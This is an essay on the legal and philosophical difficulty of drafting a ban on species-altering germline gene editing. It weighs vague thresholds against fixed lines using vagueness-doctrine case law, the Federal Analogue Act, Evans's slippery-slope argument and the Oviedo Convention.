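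The CCR5 gene makes a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Some people inherit a version that lacks 32 letters of DNA, and those with two copies of it resist the most common strains of the virus. He Jiankui tried to disable the gene in twins, but the changes he presented differed from the natural one. He may have introduced DNA sequences that no human being had ever had, to produce a trait that some people already have. His experiment would fall under a law against new sequences but not under one against new traits. But new sequences are a poor measure of how far the species has changed, because every child is born with new mutations.

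He Jiankui's experiment exposed two children to unknown risks to protect them from an infection they could have avoided in other ways. Most complaints about it had little to do with the size of the change. To prevent a repetition, a government needs a rule about safety and medical need rather than a ban on species-altering experiments, even if everybody agreed on what the ban meant.

The artificial chromosome is one of Annas's own examples, but it doesn't fit the readings well. If the person who carries it cannot have children with anybody, a defence lawyer could argue that the change is not inheritable. One such person would not be a new species either, since a species needs members who can reproduce with one another. Annas's second test, whether the person could reproduce sexually with a human, does cover the case. Read literally, however, it would also cover any experiment that left a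 child infertile, and infertile people are obviously human. A drafter could repair the test by limiting it to changes that would let people reproduce only with others who have the same change.

The repaired test would be fairly clear, but it might rarely apply. Kornienko described several ways to create a reproductive barrier, including changes to the genes that let sperm and egg recognise each other and large rearrangements of the chromosomes. None appears to benefit the child, and each seems to carry health risks. She expected governments to ban them anyway as a form of involuntary sterilisation.

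IVF creates a different problem for Annas, because it suggests that doctors have already made a necessary trait optional. Before the first IVF birth in 1978, every human being had been conceived inside a woman's body, so IVF altered the species if that is the trait in question. But Annas wrote about sexual reproduction, so he presumably meant the trait of having come from the union of an egg and a sperm. IVF did not change that trait, and only cloning would.

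His test does not indicate which description to use, though. A defender can reply that where a child is conceived does not matter, but that descent from a mother and a father is fundamental to human life. That may well be right, but the defender is then relying on a judgement about what is fundamental, as with the very strong child.

### Many small steps

The fourth case is an example of splitting. Suppose that the law forbids changes larger than *T*, and that a laboratory makes changes of size *d*, where *d* is smaller than *T*. Each change is lawful. If the changes add up, the total after *n* steps is *nd*, and

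$$nd > T \quad \text{whenever} \quad n > \frac{T}{d}.$$

Under the law that forbids more than twenty genetic changes, a family could make five changes in each generation. The total would reach twenty-five in the fifth generation, and nobody would have broken the law.

Unlike the paradox of the heap, which needs a vague word, splitting also works against an exact number. Making *T* more precise therefore doesn't help, and it may make matters worse because everyone would know how large a step they could take without breaking the ban. A ban on any inheritable change avoids the problem, since even the smallest step is unlawful.

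A legislature that wanted to keep a threshold of degree would have to count the steps together. To do that, it would first have to decide what to measure. Let *D*(*x*, *y*) be the size of the difference between two genomes, let *x*₀ be a family's genome before any editing, and let *x*ₙ be its genome after *n* edits. If *D* behaves like a distance, then

$$D(x_0, x_n) \le D(x_0, x_1) + D(x_1, x_2) + \dots + D(x_{n-1}, x_n).$$

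If a law adds up a family's edits, an edit and its later reversal count as two changes, even though the family is back where it started. Measuring the total change from the starting point avoids this mistake but requires a record of the starting point. A standard reference genome can't replace that record, because even an unedited person differs from it at millions of places. Officials would also have to separate the edits from ordinary inheritance, because each child's genome combines DNA from two parents.

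They would also need records spanning a century or more and every country where the family had sought treatment. Some edited people would surely object to lifelong monitoring of themselves and their children. The law would also have to specify who is responsible. The clinic that makes the last edit may have done nothing more drastic than the clinics before it, and it may not know what they did.

Ordinary reproduction can also produce a child who exceeds the limit of twenty edits, with no laboratory involved. If a man and a woman each have fifteen edits, present in both copies of the relevant genes, and no two edits are at the same place, their child will inherit all thirty. Few people would accept a law that stopped the couple from having children. A more acceptable rule would apply only to clinics and would require them to check both parents' histories before making another edit.

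A law could also forbid plans to evade the threshold, much as American banking law forbids splitting up cash transactions to avoid a reporting requirement. This would cover a single laboratory that divided its project into stages, but not a series of parents who each wanted a small advantage for their own child and had no plan for the species.

How serious the problem is depends on which cumulative change people fear. Small edits are unlikely to add up to a separate species, because edited people would have children with unedited people and different parents would want different things. They could more easily add up to a large change in one trait that nearly all parents value, such as health, but a gradual improvement in the whole population's health would be hard to call a catastrophe. Splitting a large change into small edits is most worrying when the edits look good to each family but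 turn out badly when everyone makes them.

### Objections to the purpose of the ban

The objection that such a ban is either too broad or too weak concerns how well the ban fits its purpose. Several critics have attacked the purpose itself. If they are right, even a perfectly worded ban would forbid acts that nobody has good reason to forbid.

Juengst thought the dispute was ultimately about tolerance for genetic diversity. In a remark quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he said that appeals to "species integrity" are about as helpful here as appeals to "racial purity" are in designing population research. The comparison is harsh, because Annas wanted the ban to protect human equality, but Juengst had found a real tension. A treaty that describes some genetic changes as departures from humanity might encourage people to see anyone born with those changes as less than human, which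 is exactly the attitude Annas feared. Explicitly extending human rights to engineered people would reduce this danger.

Fenton (2007), in *Genetic enhancement*, objected to Annas's use of human rights. People often treat rights as trumps, so that a technology that violates them must be abandoned whatever its benefits. Fenton argued that anyone who uses rights this way has to show that a violation will actually occur, and that Annas had not done so.

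Annas could answer that governments often forbid things because of what might happen. For example, they restrict the possession of dangerous weapons without proving that each owner will hurt someone. This is a fair reply, but it bases the argument on a risk of future violations, which has to be weighed against the benefits of the technology. An appeal to rights would no longer be enough to justify the ban, and Annas would need evidence that the risk is substantial.

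The philosopher Terrance McConnell argued in *Genetic Enhancement, Human Nature, and Rights* (2010) that no plausible account of human nature could support a prohibition on enhancement. Such an account would have to identify traits that human beings share, that enhancement would threaten, and that human rights depend on. Traits that meet all three conditions are hard to find. Language and reasoning seem important enough, but newborn babies have rights without having either. Enhancement would also probably strengthen these abilities. Membership of the species includes babies, but enhanced people would normally be members too.

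A related objection is that the human genome has no moral status of its own. Gregg (2021) took this view in *Regulating genetic engineering guided by human dignity, not genetic essentialism*, and also complained that people in these debates usually leave "human dignity" undefined. Annas can accept much of this, because his tests of 2000 concern bodies, reproduction and recognition, and neither refers to a particular DNA sequence. The objection has more force against the convention of 2002, which forbids any intentional inheritable change.

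### A reading between the two

The first premise of the dilemma allows only two readings, but many others lie between them. A child engineered to have gills would not belong to a new biological species, but most people would agree that the experiment had altered something basic about being human, and that restoring a common gene variant had not. A ban that distinguished these two cases would be narrower than the first reading and stronger than the second.

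A ban that rests on a vague degree of change would have borderline cases. Bostrom and Savulescu did not think this kind of vagueness was a serious defect by itself when they discussed "enhancement", another word with unclear limits, since shoes enhance feet and learning to read physically changes the brain. They said that a line between objectionable enhancements and ordinary ones "need not be sharp", because many useful philosophical terms are vague. But they required the account of what counts to be intelligible and not arbitrary, and the distinction to matter morally. If nobody can meet these conditions, they argued, people should judge each practice by its particular effects, such as who has access to it and what it costs.

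Their conditions apply equally well to "species-altering", although a philosopher can live with more uncertainty than a researcher who faces prison.

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Agar tried to draw a line of degree. He called an enhancement radical if it improves significant abilities to levels far beyond what is currently possible for human beings, and moderate if it improves them to levels within or close to the current human range. He accepted many moderate enhancements and opposed radical ones. Both categories exclude medical treatment, since writers on the subject, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement*, usually reserve "enhancement" for interventions that go beyond restoring or sustaining health.

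"Far beyond" is vague, but it refers to something people can observe. Doctors and sports officials record how long people live and how fast they run. Annas's second tier, for improvements in characteristics that some existing humans have, came close to the same idea. His tiers left open the case of the child three times as strong as anyone alive. Agar's distinction settles it, because that enhancement would be radical.

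A lawmaker could combine these ideas in a middle reading. An experiment would alter the species if its designers intended to give a person an inheritable level of some important ability far beyond that of anyone alive on a stated date. This rule would allow restoring a common variant. It would not cover He Jiankui's experiment either, because some people already resist HIV, so safety law would have to cover it. The artificial chromosome would need a separate clause, because being unable to reproduce with others is not a high level of any ability.

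The stated date matters because a large change could be split into small steps. If the law always compared a child with people alive at the time of the experiment, each generation of edited people would raise the limit for the next. A fixed date keeps the comparison the same however many steps a family takes, so officials could look at the ability the next edit is meant to produce without counting earlier edits. The fixed date does not address changes that remain within the existing range, such as an edit that made nearly everyone as shy as the shyest people now are. On Daniels's account that could change human nature, but the middle reading would allow it.

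Nobody could examine an edited embryo and say with confidence how clever the adult would be, because traits such as intelligence and height depend on many genes and on a person's environment and history. The middle reading therefore refers to what the designers intended. A prosecutor could use their plans, earlier animal experiments and promises to parents as evidence. But a test of intention would cover a crank's hopeless attempt and miss a careless experiment with an enormous unintended effect. Adding "or likely" would cover the careless experiment if experts could have foreseen the result.

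Showing that the line matters morally is harder. Annas drew one because ordinary and enhanced people might stop treating one another as equals. Kornienko gave two reasons to doubt that the size of a genetic change predicts this. First, racists have treated other groups as separate subspecies without any genetic basis, so hostility can arise when the differences are trivial. Second, professional basketball players and academic mathematicians are far above average in some abilities, yet neither group has produced a supremacist movement. The second reason is weaker, because these abilities lie within the human range and the children of athletes and mathematicians do not reliably inherit them. A defender of the middle reading still needs some evidence that danger increases with the size of the change.

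Agar's reasons largely concerned the good of the enhanced person, who might lose touch with the experiences and relationships that make a human life valuable. Many people would see this as a reason to refuse radical enhancement for themselves. It is a stronger reason for a legal ban when the enhancement is done to an embryo, because the parents would be choosing for someone who cannot refuse.

If defenders can give a convincing reason for it, the middle reading answers the dilemma as its critics stated it, because it allows the repair of disease genes and a laboratory could be shown to have broken it. The remaining disputes would be about particular abilities. For example, the longest recorded human life was 122 years, and someone would have to decide whether an edit meant to let people live to 140 goes far beyond that or only a little.

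## The case that courts and agencies can make vague bans work

A laboratory planning an edit that might let people live to 140 would want to know beforehand whether that is "far beyond" the record of 122, but it couldn't tell from the wording of the ban. Defenders of vague laws reply that no law can be written to cover every case in advance. Courts and agencies settle the unclear cases as they arise, and the defenders think the results are usually clear enough for people to follow.

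### Rules with a core and a fringe

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart said in a 1958 talk, quoted in Harvard's *legal theory* materials, that general words must have "a core of settled meaning" and will also have a penumbra of debatable cases. He illustrated this with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly bans cars, but it is unclear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates or toy cars.

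*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of Hart's book *The Concept of Law*, calls this feature of rules "open texture" and gives two reasons why lawmakers cannot get rid of it. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not fully decided what they want. When they banned vehicles from the park, they decided that peace there mattered more than letting cars in, but not whether it also mattered more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because nobody had thought of one. Somebody has to make that choice when such a case arises, and making it gives the lawmakers a more definite aim.

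The child engineered to be three times as strong as anyone alive is a similar case for Annas's 2000 ban. On Hart's view, we should expect such gaps in general rules about things nobody has done yet. Annas could have closed this one by permanently fixing the meaning of "fundamental", but Hart thought lawmakers who do this settle future questions "in the dark".

The American legal scholar Lon Fuller went further. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller used this counterexample to argue that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself. If he was right, applying even a ban on "any inheritable genetic change" requires considering the ban's purpose, and precise bans have less of an advantage than they seem to. They still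 have some advantage, because people who disagree about the truck will agree that a ban on vehicles covers nearly all cars.

Hart thought different subjects call for different kinds of law. A plain rule against killing works because it almost always matters more than anything else about the situation that someone was killed, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to describe. For matters like a "fair rate" or a "safe system" of work, a legislature can set a general standard and have an agency turn it into detailed rules for each industry, with no penalties until those rules exist. For activities like driving, the law can require reasonable care and let courts correct people afterwards.

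Hart recommended reasonable care as a standard only where the circumstances, however varied, involve "familiar features of common experience". Nearly everyone knows something about traffic, and courts have decided many negligence cases. A ban on altering the human species would lack both advantages, because hardly anyone has experience of doing that and a court might wait decades between prosecutions. Hart's account therefore supports having an agency publish rules before anyone faces punishment much more than it supports letting judges define a vague crime case by case.

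### Standards that make people deliberate

Waldron (2011), in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, argued that vague standards can guide people, which their critics deny. His example was a statute, at issue in a 1917 Ohio case, about driving at a reasonable speed. A driver has to look at the road and the traffic and work out what speed is appropriate. Waldron argued that the statute guides drivers by directing them to use their practical reasoning, and that it respects their dignity and capacity for agency as much as a numerical limit does.

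The same argument applies to a threshold of degree in genetics. A researcher limited to twenty changes only has to count them, but one forbidden to alter a fundamental human characteristic has to think about how the edit would affect the child's life and relations with other people, which the ban is meant to protect.

Waldron's later chapter, *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, acknowledges that people's judgements about their own conduct may be hard to align with those officials make later. Drivers and police officers at least share experience of the same roads, but a geneticist and a prosecutor may have quite different ideas of what is fundamental to being human. The geneticist could then go to prison for acting on an honest and careful judgement.

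The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott argued more broadly, in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (1997), that vagueness cannot be eliminated from law and that it leaves some legal questions without a determinate answer. He later argued, in *The Value of Vagueness*, that vague law is sometimes better than precise law. Precise law can also be arbitrary, as when the twenty-change law forbids a harmless twenty-first repair. A vague standard lets lawmakers leave the details to courts and can encourage people to avoid creating risks without waiting for detailed instructions.

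Leaving the details to courts makes sense only where courts are competent to work them out. Judges have a good claim to be able to decide what counts as careless driving, but a weaker claim to be able to decide which traits are fundamental to humanity. Asgeirsson, who has written a book on vagueness in law, agrees with Endicott that vagueness is sometimes useful but warns against overestimating its value.

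Asgeirsson also argues that Endicott and Waldron credit vagueness with benefits that come from a closely related feature of words. A word like "reasonable" combines several considerations that have no common scale, such as the width of a road and the urgency of a journey. If so, a drafter can keep the benefits while making the law less vague. A ban could list the considerations, such as how many people a change would affect, how much it would affect each of them and whether anyone could reverse it. Judges would still have to weigh these against one another, but researchers would know which considerations counted.

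### Keeping people away from the edge

A vague threshold may deter people better than a sharp one. A laboratory can safely make twenty changes under the twenty-change law, but under a ban on altering the species, nobody knows exactly how far they can go, so anyone who wants to be safe has to stop well short. Vagueness also makes splitting riskier, because a laboratory can't reliably stay just below the threshold at every step if it doesn't know where the threshold is.

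American judges have accepted this reasoning. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025), the Supreme Court has held that it is "not unfair to require" anyone who deliberately goes close to the line to bear the risk of crossing it.

The drawback is that people abandon lawful work too. Suppose that a project is worth *b* to a laboratory, that a conviction would cost it *F*, and that the chance of a conviction is *p*. A laboratory that cares only about its expected gains and losses will drop the project if

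$$pF > b, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{b}{F}.$$

If the project is worth $5 million and a conviction would cost $100 million, a 6 per cent chance of conviction is enough to stop it, even though a court would very probably have acquitted. The loss to society could be much larger than $5 million, because *b* leaves out what patients would have gained. The deterrent also works best on the people the public has least reason to fear, since a researcher who badly wants to be famous has a large *b* and may go ahead anyway.

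The harm from deterring people depends on what falls just below the ban's threshold. Few people will regret it if a vague drug law deters somebody from selling a doubtful new stimulant, but a vague ban on genetic research could deter somebody from developing a treatment.

### When American courts strike a law down

Under the US Constitution's void-for-vagueness doctrine, a criminal law is invalid if it fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it punishes, or if it is so lacking in standards that it invites arbitrary enforcement. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Supreme Court considers arbitrary enforcement the more important ground. But courts are usually reluctant to strike down a law for vagueness. They presume that an Act of Congress is valid, interpret it narrowly if that will save it, and normally consider only whether it is too vague as applied to the defendant.

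In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law. A felon caught with a gun usually faced at most ten years in prison, but faced at least fifteen after three convictions for a "violent felony". The law listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives as violent felonies, then added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The government argued that Samuel Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun counted.

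Under the Court's earlier decisions, judges had to imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime and estimate how dangerous it was, rather than look at what Johnson had done with the shotgun. The majority found it unclear how to measure the risk of an imaginary crime and how much risk was enough for the law to apply. It thought each uncertainty might be tolerable alone, but that together they made the law too unpredictable.

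A ban on altering the species has both kinds of uncertainty, because a court would have to choose a way to measure the change and then decide how much is too much. But the case is also somewhat reassuring for drafters, because the U.S. Supreme Court said that it did not generally doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. It also repeated a 1913 remark that the law often makes "a man's fate" depend on judging a matter of degree correctly.

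A species law would apply to an actual experiment, so it looks safer than the clause in *Johnson*. It would be less safe if the experiment stopped at an embryo, because the court would have to imagine the person the embryo might have become and how others would have treated that person. The middle reading, which depends on the level of ability the designers intended to produce, would keep the court closer to facts it could establish.

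The justices also rejected one possible defense of vague bans, that a law is valid so long as some acts clearly break it. They pointed out that the Court had once struck down a ban on charging an "unjust or unreasonable rate", even though $1,000 for a pound of sugar would obviously be unreasonable. In philosophy, clear cases are enough to show that a vague word has a use, but American constitutional law can demand more of a criminal statute. A ban on altering the species could therefore be void even if everyone agreed that giving a child gills would violate it.

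*Johnson* is also evidence against relying on courts to make a vague law clearer over time. Justice Antonin Scalia called the Court's effort to interpret the clause "a failed enterprise" in the majority opinion. The Court had interpreted it in four earlier cases, and its approach kept changing. It compared the crime with the nearest one on the list in the first case, asked whether the crime was "purposeful, violent, and aggressive" in the second, relied on statistics in the third, and used statistics to confirm common sense in the fourth. The lower courts disagreed about what they were supposed to consider.

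Two of his colleagues thought he had given up too early. Justice Samuel Alito wanted to save the clause by looking at what the defendant had actually done. Justice Clarence Thomas thought ordinary interpretation could settle the case, because possessing a shotgun is too remote from injuring anyone with it. He also doubted that the vagueness doctrine has a sound basis in the Constitution.

The U.S. Supreme Court extended *Johnson* to deportation in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018). The government wanted to deport James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident with two burglary convictions, for committing a "crime of violence". The definition again required judges to assess the risk posed by the ordinary case of a crime, and the Court held that it was too vague for the same reasons. The government had argued for a less demanding test because deportation is not a criminal punishment. According to UC Davis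 School of Law's *Opinion analysis*, four justices rejected this argument, but Justice Neil Gorsuch, who supplied the fifth vote, did not join that part of the opinion. A scientist who stood to lose a licence might cite *Dimaya*, but could not be sure that it applied.

Gorsuch also justified the vagueness doctrine by the separation of powers, a reason Chemerinsky describes as novel in *What Sessions v. Dimaya means for immigration law*. On this view, a vague law is objectionable partly because it hands the legislature's work to somebody else. This objection counts against the argument that vague laws are good because they delegate decisions.

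It is hard to predict from these cases how a species-altering ban would fare. The legal scholar Johnson (2023) argues that the test of fair notice and arbitrary enforcement "hardly explains" which laws the Court has struck down, and that it gives little guidance for future cases.

### What a professional should foresee in Europe

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids a state to punish anyone for an act that was not a crime when they committed it. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that this also requires a criminal law to be foreseeable. People must be able to tell from the law's wording and, if necessary, from courts' interpretation of it, which acts will make them liable.

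The Court applied this test to a vague definition in *Cantoni v. France* (1996). French law allowed only pharmacists to sell medicines, and it was unclear whether some products, such as vitamin C, counted as medicines. A supermarket manager convicted of selling such products argued that he could not have known the sales were illegal. The Court ruled against him, saying that a law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to understand it, and that professionals can be expected to take special care in assessing the risks of their work.

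This test suits a ban on research better than a ban that applies to everybody, because people who edit embryos do it deliberately and usually work in institutions that can pay for a lawyer. But the lawyer needs some basis for advice. French courts had already decided cases about medicines before the supermarket manager's case reached Strasbourg, whereas the first laboratory to ask about a new ban on altering the species would have no decisions to consult.

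In *S.W. v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that national courts may clarify a crime gradually, as long as the development is consistent with the essence of the offence and people could reasonably have foreseen it. A court could probably extend a ban from gills to wings on that basis, but extending it to a lifespan of 140 years would be harder to defend.

### Drugs that resemble banned drugs

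American drug law contains a threshold of degree that courts have applied for decades. In the 1980s underground chemists were making slight changes to the molecules of banned drugs to produce new ones that no law yet covered. Congress responded in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, usually called the Federal Analogue Act. If a substance is meant for human consumption, the Act treats it as a banned drug when it meets two conditions:

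- Its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on one of the two strictest federal lists, known as schedules I and II.
- Its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to or greater than that of such a drug, or the seller claims or intends that it will be.

Congress dropped an "and" that had joined these conditions in an earlier bill, and prosecutors once argued that a substance only had to meet one of them. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal district judge in Colorado rejected that reading because it would cover caffeine, a stimulant, and even powdered sugar passed off as cocaine. Requiring both conditions excludes these substances, although each condition is vague by itself. A ban on altering the species could become narrower in the same way, by requiring both a large change in an important ability and a change that descendants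 can inherit.

Damon Forbes and his co-defendants were accused of selling alphaethyltryptamine, or AET, which the Upjohn company had marketed as an antidepressant in 1960 and later withdrew because of its side effects. Prosecutors said AET was substantially similar to two banned hallucinogens. One government chemist thought it was similar because all three drugs belong to the tryptamine family and have some hallucinogenic and stimulant effect. Another thought it was not, because AET is a primary amine and the other two are tertiary amines. The scientists also did not agree on a method for determining similarity.

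The same prosecutors' office had declined to charge Forbes over AET two years earlier, citing the second chemist's opinion. The judge found that nothing had changed since then except the prosecutors and the chemists they chose. He dismissed the case on both grounds of the vagueness doctrine, but he ruled only on AET and did not hold that "substantially similar" is always too vague.

Defendants have cited *Forbes* ever since, usually without success. For example, the *Memorandum of Amicus Curiae National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers* argued that the Act gave ordinary people no fair notice that it covered UR-144 and XLR-11, two chemicals used in synthetic marijuana. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held in *United States v. Fedida* (2013) that the Act was not vague when applied to these chemicals. In *United States of America v. Brett Lawton* (2019), experts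 disagreed about whether the small differences between two molecules mattered. The Second Circuit treated this as an ordinary question of fact, for a jury to decide after hearing the experts.

This makes the Act easier to enforce, but it prevents courts from clarifying the threshold as Hart described. Later judges can follow a judge's decision about what "reasonable care" requires, but a jury gives no reasons when it decides that one molecule resembles another, and another jury may decide differently about the same molecule. The uncertainty can remain even within a single trial. In *United States v. Requena* (2020), the indictment named six chemicals, and the Second Circuit upheld the convictions even though the jurors did not have to agree on which of the six was an analogue.

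*Requena* also shows why Congress wanted a threshold of degree. Brian Requena and Andrew Raymond ran a company in Los Angeles that bought synthetic cannabinoids from China, sprayed them on leaves and sold the result as "herbal incense". Whenever the Drug Enforcement Administration listed the chemical they were using, they sold off their stock at a discount and ordered a different one intended to produce the same high, so a list alone would always have been one chemical behind them. By 2014, each man was taking between $50,000 and $100,000 a week in profit. Each received fifteen years in prison for the analogue offence and a further term for money laundering.

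Congress has also listed whole classes of chemicals. In 2012 it put the synthetic cannabinoid JWH-018 on schedule I by name, together with several families of similar compounds defined by their structure. The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 permanently added a class of substances structurally related to fentanyl, an extremely strong opioid. A chemist can check whether a molecule belongs to such a class without having to judge whether it is similar enough to another substance. But the class may include molecules that are harmless or medically useful.

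The record of the Analogue Act gives some, but limited, support to vague bans. Prosecutors have successfully used its threshold of degree against people who were plainly trying to evade the law. They had a well-defined starting point, because every comparison is with a drug on a published list. A ban on altering the species would have no such list, and many of the people it affected would be trying to cure diseases.

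### Repairs and what they cost

Lawmakers can make a vague ban fairer or easier to enforce in several ways. Each reduces one half of the dilemma, that the ban is too broad or too weak, but most create a new problem.

One possible remedy is to punish only people who knew what they were doing. The judge in *Forbes* thought the Analogue Act had no such requirement, which made its vagueness worse, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) that the Act does require knowledge. Stephen McFadden had supplied a video shop in Virginia with "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine, often under labels claiming that they contained no banned drugs or analogues. The Court held that prosecutors could prove knowledge by showing that McFadden knew the powder was a controlled substance, even if he did not know which one. They could also prove it by showing that he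 knew the specific features that made the powder an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act.

A knowledge requirement narrows a ban by protecting people who had no reason to suspect that they were breaking it. It also makes the ban harder to enforce, because prosecutors have to prove a state of mind as well as an act. The size of both effects depends on what the defendant must know. A geneticist normally knows exactly which edit she made. If prosecutors need to prove only that, the requirement hardly helps her, because her doubt is about whether the edit counts as "fundamental". If they must prove that she knew it was fundamental, she can say that she sincerely believed otherwise. The Court noted in *McFadden* that drug dealers' evasive behaviour can be evidence of what they knew, but a researcher who publishes her plans leaves no such evidence.

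A government can also offer advance rulings, in which an official tells a researcher whether a proposed experiment would be lawful. Researchers could then do much of the lawful work that a vague ban would otherwise deter. But the rulings must bind prosecutors. The *Forbes* defendants had relied on the earlier decision not to prosecute, which was something like an informal ruling, and the same office then charged them. Even with binding rulings, officials are likely to be too cautious, because they will get more blame for approving a disastrous experiment than for refusing a useful one. They might also become too friendly with the laboratories that consult them regularly, and nobody outside would know unless the government published the rulings.

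Licensing goes further, because it requires researchers to ask first. A prosecutor would only have to show that a laboratory acted without a licence, which deals well with the complaint that nobody could prove a violation. Licensing works properly only if researchers can tell when they need a licence, which was a difficulty with Annas's proposed agency. A law could solve this by requiring anyone who wants to make an inheritable change to an embryo to apply, whatever the size of the change, and having the agency refuse a licence if the change would alter a fundamental human characteristic. The duty to apply would then rest on a categorical line, and only the agency would have to judge the degree of change. However, every harmless repair would have to wait for a decision, and a slow or hostile agency could turn the scheme into a complete ban that nobody had voted for.

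Publishing examples is easier. The Supreme Court struck down a law requiring people to show police "credible and reliable" identification, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that it might have survived if it had listed acceptable documents. A list of forbidden and permitted edits would similarly make a species law less likely to catch acceptable work and easier to enforce against the forbidden edits. If the list is complete, however, people can design around it, as Requena and Raymond did. If it only illustrates a general phrase, the examples need to have something obvious in common. In *Johnson*, Scalia illustrated the problem with a list of "fire-engine red, light pink, maroon, navy blue" and other shades of red, where navy blue doesn't fit. Annas's examples from 2000 had the same defect, because gills and wings suggest that the ban is about strange bodies, but cloning produces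 a person with an ordinary one.

Finally, a legislature can keep the vague phrase, have an agency write the detailed rules, and delay penalties until those rules exist. This is Hart's solution for fair rates and safe working conditions. It probably addresses both halves of the dilemma better than the other fixes, because an agency can allow the repair of disease genes, forbid adding gills, and revise its rules when someone invents a new technique. Researchers would know in advance what is forbidden, and prosecutors would have something definite to prove.

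The agency would also have a great deal of power. The judge in *Forbes* objected to laws that leave basic policy to prosecutors and juries. Rules written by unelected specialists raise a similar concern, although the specialists at least publish their decisions before anyone is punished. A legislature can require them to give reasons, let courts review their decisions and keep the right to overrule them. These safeguards help more with carelessness and favouritism than with the deeper problem that the question is only partly scientific. Geneticists can estimate how long an edited child is likely to live, but they have no special authority to decide whether people who live to 140 have lost something fundamental to being human.

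## The case for a fixed line instead

If every inheritable edit were banned, an agency would not have to decide whether people who live to 140 have lost something fundamental. The edit would be illegal because the person's children could inherit it, and an official could usually establish that from the laboratory's records. A limit of twenty changes would work in much the same way, once the law had defined what counts as one change.

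Fixed lines are also hard to move by small steps. A threshold of degree can drift without anybody deciding to move it, because each time an agency allows an experiment slightly larger than the last, "fundamental" comes to mean something slightly larger, and the next applicant can cite the decision. But someone who wants to relax a ban on all inheritable edits has to persuade a legislature to repeal it or write an exception, and opponents will hear about the attempt.

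A limit of zero is easier to defend than other limits. The economist Thomas Schelling, discussing why armies did not use poison gas against each other in the Second World War, pointed out that "no gas" is a simple limit, whereas "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. If a legislature permits twenty edits, someone who needs twenty-one will soon ask for a small adjustment. People who need one edit will also object to a complete ban, but they have to ask the legislature to give up a principle, which is harder.

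### Barriers and speed bumps

The sociologist John Evans has relied most on this resistance to small steps. In *Setting ethical limits on human gene editing*, Evans (2021) treated the debate as a slippery slope and a moral limit as a barrier across it. He had explained how the slope works in an earlier essay for OUPblog. At the top is an act that everyone accepts, treating a sick person with a genetic change that their children cannot inherit. This gets people used to genetic changes and makes the next act a little easier to accept, and so on down to an unequal society that designs people for particular purposes. People who want the treatment but fear such a society can still step onto the slope if they trust a barrier further down.

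Evans distinguished barriers from conditions, which he called speed bumps. A condition only delays people on their way down the slope until they meet it. One can test a proposed limit by supposing that scientists have fully met it and asking whether it still forbids the society at the bottom of the slope. A safety requirement fails this test because designing people might become safe. A requirement of parental choice fails because parents could choose any modification. A health requirement fails because the World Health Organization defines health as complete physical, mental and social wellbeing, and parents could describe almost any advantage as part of that.

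The line between somatic and germline editing is fixed, because germline editing would stay on the far side of it however safe or popular it became. But Evans thought this barrier no longer held, since scientists were already planning to cross it. He found most of the possible replacements further down the slippery slope too weak.

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine proposed a replacement in 2017. According to *Is Malaysia Ready for Human Gene Editing*, they recommended allowing trials of heritable editing only if no reasonable alternative exists, the gene strongly causes or predisposes people to a disease, and the edit converts it to a version that is common in the population and associated with ordinary health. Evans judged this barrier unstable.

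The word "disease" is one weak point. Noema's *The Ethics And Potential Of Editing Humans* asks whether parents could edit a gene that makes 80 per cent of its carriers ill, then asks the same about 50 and 20 per cent. Answering requires a threshold of degree. The word "treatment" is just as weak. Scott (2024), in *Heritable human genome editing*, argued that people in the policy debate largely use it as a proxy for having a serious purpose. The requirement to use a common version of the gene seems stronger, because it would forbid any wholly new sequence, even a safe one.

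Evans's own candidate was a barrier at the median. Parents could raise a child to the middle value in the population on any trait, but no higher. This would help the genetically disadvantaged without letting anyone else get further ahead.

Unlike a limit at the average, a limit at the median also resists splitting. Suppose that five children score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 on some trait. Their average is 4, so the lowest child's parents may raise that child to 4. That raises the average to 4.6, which becomes the limit for the next family. The median of the original scores is 3, and it stays at 3 even if the two lowest children rise to 3.

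The same is true of any population. Let *m* be the median. Raising people from below *m* to at most *m* leaves the number of people at or below *m* unchanged, and it cannot reduce the number at or above *m*. So *m* is still the median, and edits that obey the rule cannot raise the limit for the next family.

A line at the median would allow parents to repair a disease gene, because the median person does not have the disease, and it would have barred He Jiankui from giving children an uncommon resistance to HIV. But like the middle reading, it would be hard to apply to traits such as intelligence, which nobody can reliably predict from an embryo. Drafters would also have to choose a population, since the median height in the Netherlands differs from the median height in the world. The rule would also forbid reducing a child's risk of cancer below the ordinary level, which few people would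 regard as a step towards dystopia.

Not everyone accepts the slippery slope argument. Cwik (2020), in *Revising, Correcting, and Transferring Genes*, questioned whether the germline boundary is fundamental and whether crossing it would lead to the outcomes people fear. Evans's conclusion about the boundary also concerns a debate among scientists and ethicists, and the law can keep a boundary that they have abandoned.

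### Three disputed words in a treaty

Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention is the best-known legal version of the germline line. It allows doctors and scientists to change the human genome for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, as long as they do not aim to make "any modification in the genome of any descendants". Lawyers have found room for argument in the words "aim", "modification" and "genome", although the article reads like a categorical line and most people take it for one.

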